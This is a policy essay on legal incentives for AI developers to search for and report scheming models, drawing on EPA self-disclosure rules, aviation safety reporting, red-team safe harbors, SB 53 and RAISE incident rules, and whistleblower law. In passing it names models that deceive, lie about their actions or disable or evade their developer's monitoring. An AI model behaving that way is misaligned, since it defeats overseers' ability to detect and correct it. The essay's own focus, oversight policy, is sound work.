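Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for firms that report their own violations. According to EPA, its civil penalties generally have one part that reflects how serious the violation was and a second that takes back whatever the firm saved by breaking the law. Under the agency's Audit Policy, a firm that meets nine conditions can avoid all of the first part. The main conditions are that the firm must find the violation voluntarily, report it promptly, correct it quickly and prevent it from happening again (EPA 2021). A firm that meets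 every condition except having a systematic way of finding violations gets a 75% reduction in the first part.

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures cited by EHS Daily Advisor. The agency refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times, so firms had good reason to trust the offer.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared firms' early disclosures with the violations the EPA found itself, and concluded that firms had typically reported relatively minor violations. That is a bad sign for a rule about scheming, because the serious findings matter most.

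There is better evidence on what firms did after reporting. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and environmental performance. A 2008 version found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records, but none at facilities with a history of problems. Short's related work, described by Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that regulators got more from watching such firms than from warning them. A regulator that protects an AI developer for reporting a finding should therefore keep inspecting the developer, especially if the developer has hidden things before.

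### Ten thousand chemical studies

Since 1976, US law has required chemical companies to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. By 1990, some companies were complaining that high fines for late reports discouraged firms from checking their old files. The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day per violation, so withholding one study for a year could in theory cost about $9 million.

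EPA denied that it had changed its reading of the law, but it offered a deal. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) set out fixed prices for companies that agreed to search their files:

- $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans;
- $6,000 for any other late study;
- no more than $1 million per company in total.

A company that submitted only animal studies would reach the maximum at its 167th and pay nothing for the rest. EPA also promised to pursue companies that stayed out, and a participant that wrongly held back a study would face the ordinary penalties for it. EPA (1991) warned that it would look unfavorably on requests for more time from companies that had not yet submitted anything.

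Companies handed in more than 10,000 studies, according to the journalist Dan Fagin in Multinational Monitor's *Toxic Deception*. Fagin calls the program an amnesty, although companies still paid. By 1996, 123 participants had settled. If they supplied all of the studies, each handed in about 80 on average and would have paid roughly half a million dollars at the lower price.

This is strong evidence that companies will hand over damaging information when they know what it will cost them, but weaker evidence that they will look for new information, because the studies already existed. The program combined a discount with a threat, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

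An AI regulator could make a similar one-time offer for old test results and transcripts that developers never reported. It would have to convince developers that the offer would not be repeated, since a developer that expected another amnesty would have a reason to withhold its next finding.

Regulators also have to read and use the reports they receive. EPA later had to clear a backlog of about 3,000 reports of substantial risk, of which it flagged 920 as high interest. The Intercept (2021) investigated the agency's failure to make such reports public. EPA replied that it routinely used them in its assessments, but acknowledged that its database could be cumbersome. If a regulator leaves a report of a deceptive model unread, the developer is protected without any benefit to the public.

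### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation has a gentler system. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else to report safety problems to NASA. Unlike the FAA, NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns.

NASA (2021) quotes the regulation that stops the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of some other way. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their license if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

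People have sent NASA well over a million reports since 1976, which shows that they will describe their own mistakes to a neutral body that keeps their names secret. The total doesn't measure how many accidents the system prevented.

This would be hard to copy for a finding of scheming. A report to NASA doesn't ground an airline, so K is already small. There are also hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers, so removing the name from a report about an advanced model might not disguise whose it was. And a regulator that promised never to act on a report couldn't order a pause because of it.

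The aviation model suits smaller problems better. An engineer could report that monitoring had been off for three days, or that a bug had made a test impossible to fail. A neutral body could then warn other developers without naming anyone. Findings serious enough to require a pause would go to the regulator.

### Meta's internal research

Meta's experience shows why a company might want protection. In September 2021, when the company was still called Facebook, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken. According to one presentation, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Senators questioned Haugen and company executives about the research, and dozens of state attorneys general cited internal findings when they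 sued Meta in 2023.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after the leak, the company's lawyers had screened, altered and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. It said the critics had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety.

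Both accounts could be partly true. A company can approve 180 studies and still block the few most likely to hurt it, and an outsider would need a list of the rejected proposals to find out. The leak also can't explain every study that was stopped. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 project in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project more than a year before Haugen's documents appeared, and says it did so because the methods were flawed.

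A safe harbor wouldn't have spared Meta much of this, because a regulator that waives a fine still can't stop senators from holding hearings or parents from deleting an app. For an AI developer, the bad publicity from a finding of deception is part of K too.

### Terms for a developer that reports itself

Protection without conditions would let a developer ignore a danger for years and then confess when discovery looked likely. EPA's conditions are a good starting point, but several need changing for AI:

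| Condition | EPA's version | A version for deceptive models |
|---|---|---|
| Real search | The firm has an audit or another systematic way of finding violations | The developer has measured how often its search catches planted models |
| Prompt report | Within 21 days of discovery | Within days, even if the developer is unsure what the finding means |
| Reporting first | Before the government or a plaintiff would probably have found the violation | Before an employee or researcher has gone to the regulator |
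| Repair | Usually within 60 days | Outsiders retest the repaired model with methods the developer hasn't seen |
| No repeat | No closely related violation at the same site within three years | No earlier failure to search or report |
| Limits | No relief for serious actual harm | No relief for harm after the developer knew of the danger |

The deadline needs the most care, because a developer can postpone "discovery" by continuing to study an ambiguous result. EPA faced this problem with chemicals when some companies found tumors in animals and then discounted them after weighing all the other evidence. The agency said they should consider reporting such results immediately, without further evaluation. An AI rule could likewise list events that a developer must report regardless of what it thinks caused them, such as a model disabling its monitoring or lying about what it had done.

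EPA also requires the discovery to be voluntary, so violations that firms find through legally required monitoring don't qualify. Applying that condition to AI developers would be a mistake. If a rule required every developer to search for scheming, developers would lose protection for anything that search found.

The "no repeat" condition should apply to the developer's conduct, not the model's. A developer might do everything right and still find that its second model is deceptive. Losing protection for that would discourage the developer from testing its third model.

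### Liability shields and the people they affect

Some lawmakers have proposed a larger reward: protection from some lawsuits. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have let state-licensed private organizations certify AI models. Developers could have used the certificate as a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have given developers conditional immunity for some errors made by professionals using their products. It required published technical documentation instead of independent verification. Neither bill became law in 2025.

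The main objection to a complete defense is that someone still has to bear the cost of the harm. If a certified model deceives a hospital and patients are hurt, those patients would get no compensation from the developer, even though they had no say in the certification.

A shield of this kind could also reward bad searches. Suppose that the developer's entire $0.5 billion loss from undetected scheming would come from lawsuits, and that any search that finds nothing earns complete protection from them:

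| Search | Developer's gain without the shield | Developer's gain with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| $10m, catches 60% of scheming | −$55m | −$45m |
| $1m, catches 5% of scheming | −$5m | +$19m |

The shield is worth more to the developer with the weak search because that search misses more scheming, which leaves more lawsuits to block. The shield also weakens the incentive to build an honest model. Without searching or protection, lowering the chance of scheming from 5% to 4% saves the developer $5 million. With the weak search and the shield, the same reduction saves only $1 million. The certifier would have to be very good at rejecting weak searches, but it might depend on developers for its fees.

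Supporters of a shield can fairly reply that victims gain little from a right to sue if nobody has looked for the evidence they would need. A shield that produced many more thorough searches could prevent enough harm to leave people better off overall. But a narrower rule could achieve much of this by waiving regulators' fines for findings the developer reported, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. If $0.4 billion of the added $1 billion were fines, the narrower rule would reduce the developer's expected loss by $12 million, compared with $30 million under the full shield.

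Experience with environmental and aviation rules supports only this narrower kind of protection. EPA gives up penalties it would otherwise collect, but it doesn't cancel anyone else's claims. In the 1990s many US states went further, despite EPA's opposition, and let firms keep environmental audits out of court. Such secrecy would be especially harmful with a deceptive model, because the transcripts may be the only proof that it deceived anyone.

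### Researchers who test without permission

Outside researchers have found many of the known weaknesses in public AI models, often in ways that the companies' terms forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. In one case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without explanation.

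Researchers also worry about lawsuits. US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or get around the technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues found that some companies protected people looking for ordinary security holes, but that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the work, none of the seven companies examined offered comprehensive protection.

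One of two commitments that Longpre and colleagues proposed is a legal safe harbor, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or reading other people's data. A court could later judge whether they had complied, so the company's own judgment would not be final.

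Under a technical safe harbor, an AI company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, because a researcher without an account can't test the model even if they are protected from lawsuits. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could run a transparent appeals process.

The proposal is limited because a company can't waive criminal law and an attacker might pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who used a flaw to cause harm would lose it. This condition works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, since a company has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account before it knows what the user intends.

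OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for this research, finding that the obstacles came mostly from companies' terms. Some companies help researchers without changing those terms. Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave safety researchers free credit, often $1,000, but still held them to its standard usage policies.

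The broadest private offer so far came in January 2026 from HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organizations with people who test their security. Organizations that adopt its AI safe harbor promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if someone else sues. The safe harbor covers only systems the organization owns or controls, and adoption is voluntary. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has accepted these terms.

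CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) explains why such an offer was needed. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer warned that this commitment might not cover all AI research. Anthropic's policy defined good faith as testing solely to find a reportable security vulnerability, so someone studying whether Claude lies to its users might not qualify.

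A researcher who finds something may not know where to send it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) called for standard reports and a center to pass them to every affected developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, then built their own tool. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The new tool lets a researcher write one report and send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases. Whether this leads to more reports or faster repairs remains to be tested.

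Outside research also gives a developer slightly more reason to search. If it raised the chance of outside discovery from 10% to 30%, and a discovery led to the same pause, the loss from searching in the base example would fall from $49 million to $37 million. That helps, but searching would still lose the developer money. Researchers with ordinary accounts also can't test the unreleased models that staff use internally.

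### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of incident:

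- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last of these is close to scheming, and it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. But it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion helps because developers can run such tests without having to report the results, but it also means California may not learn about a deceptive model until it deceives people during ordinary work.

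The exclusion also gives developers a reason not to monitor their staff's use of a model closely, since they may discover something they have to report. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries would help more if they also stated how much of that use the developer monitored.

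New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, but a slow investigation can still delay that determination, and so the report.

The fines are small compared with the cost of a pause. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer in the base example would save $55 million by not searching, so neither state could deter it with a single fine.

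### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about canceled tests that outsiders never hear of, but they have a lot to lose by reporting them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) later credited OpenAI with being the only company it assessed that had published its whistleblowing policy.

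SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of what happens.

These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Contractors may not be covered, nor may a training engineer who comes across a transcript of a model being deceptive. California's general labor law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but canceling a test may not break the law or create a specific danger.

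An employee's protection depends partly on what the developer has promised. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test for deception before staff can use a model, skipping the test violates the law, and an employee who reports this has much better protection. If it promises only "appropriate testing", the employee would have to argue about what was appropriate. Developers therefore have a reason to make vague promises. Rule-makers could counter this by specifying the minimum tests.

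New York relies on its general labor law to protect whistleblowers, including former employees and many contractors. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report dangers as well as violations and stop companies from making them sign those rights away. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

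Legal protection can't remove all the risk of reporting. An employee who wins a retaliation case may still wait years for compensation and struggle to find another job in a small industry. A disclosure could also expose a developer's secrets, so a regulator with secure systems and technical staff is a safer recipient than the press, as long as it acts on what it receives.

If a developer caught skipping a required search had to pause, a chance of a report above 2.75% would be enough to deter it. Suppose 40 employees know about the skipped search, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 3.9%. In practice their decisions would depend on each other, and seeing a colleague fired for speaking up could bring all 40 chances close to zero.
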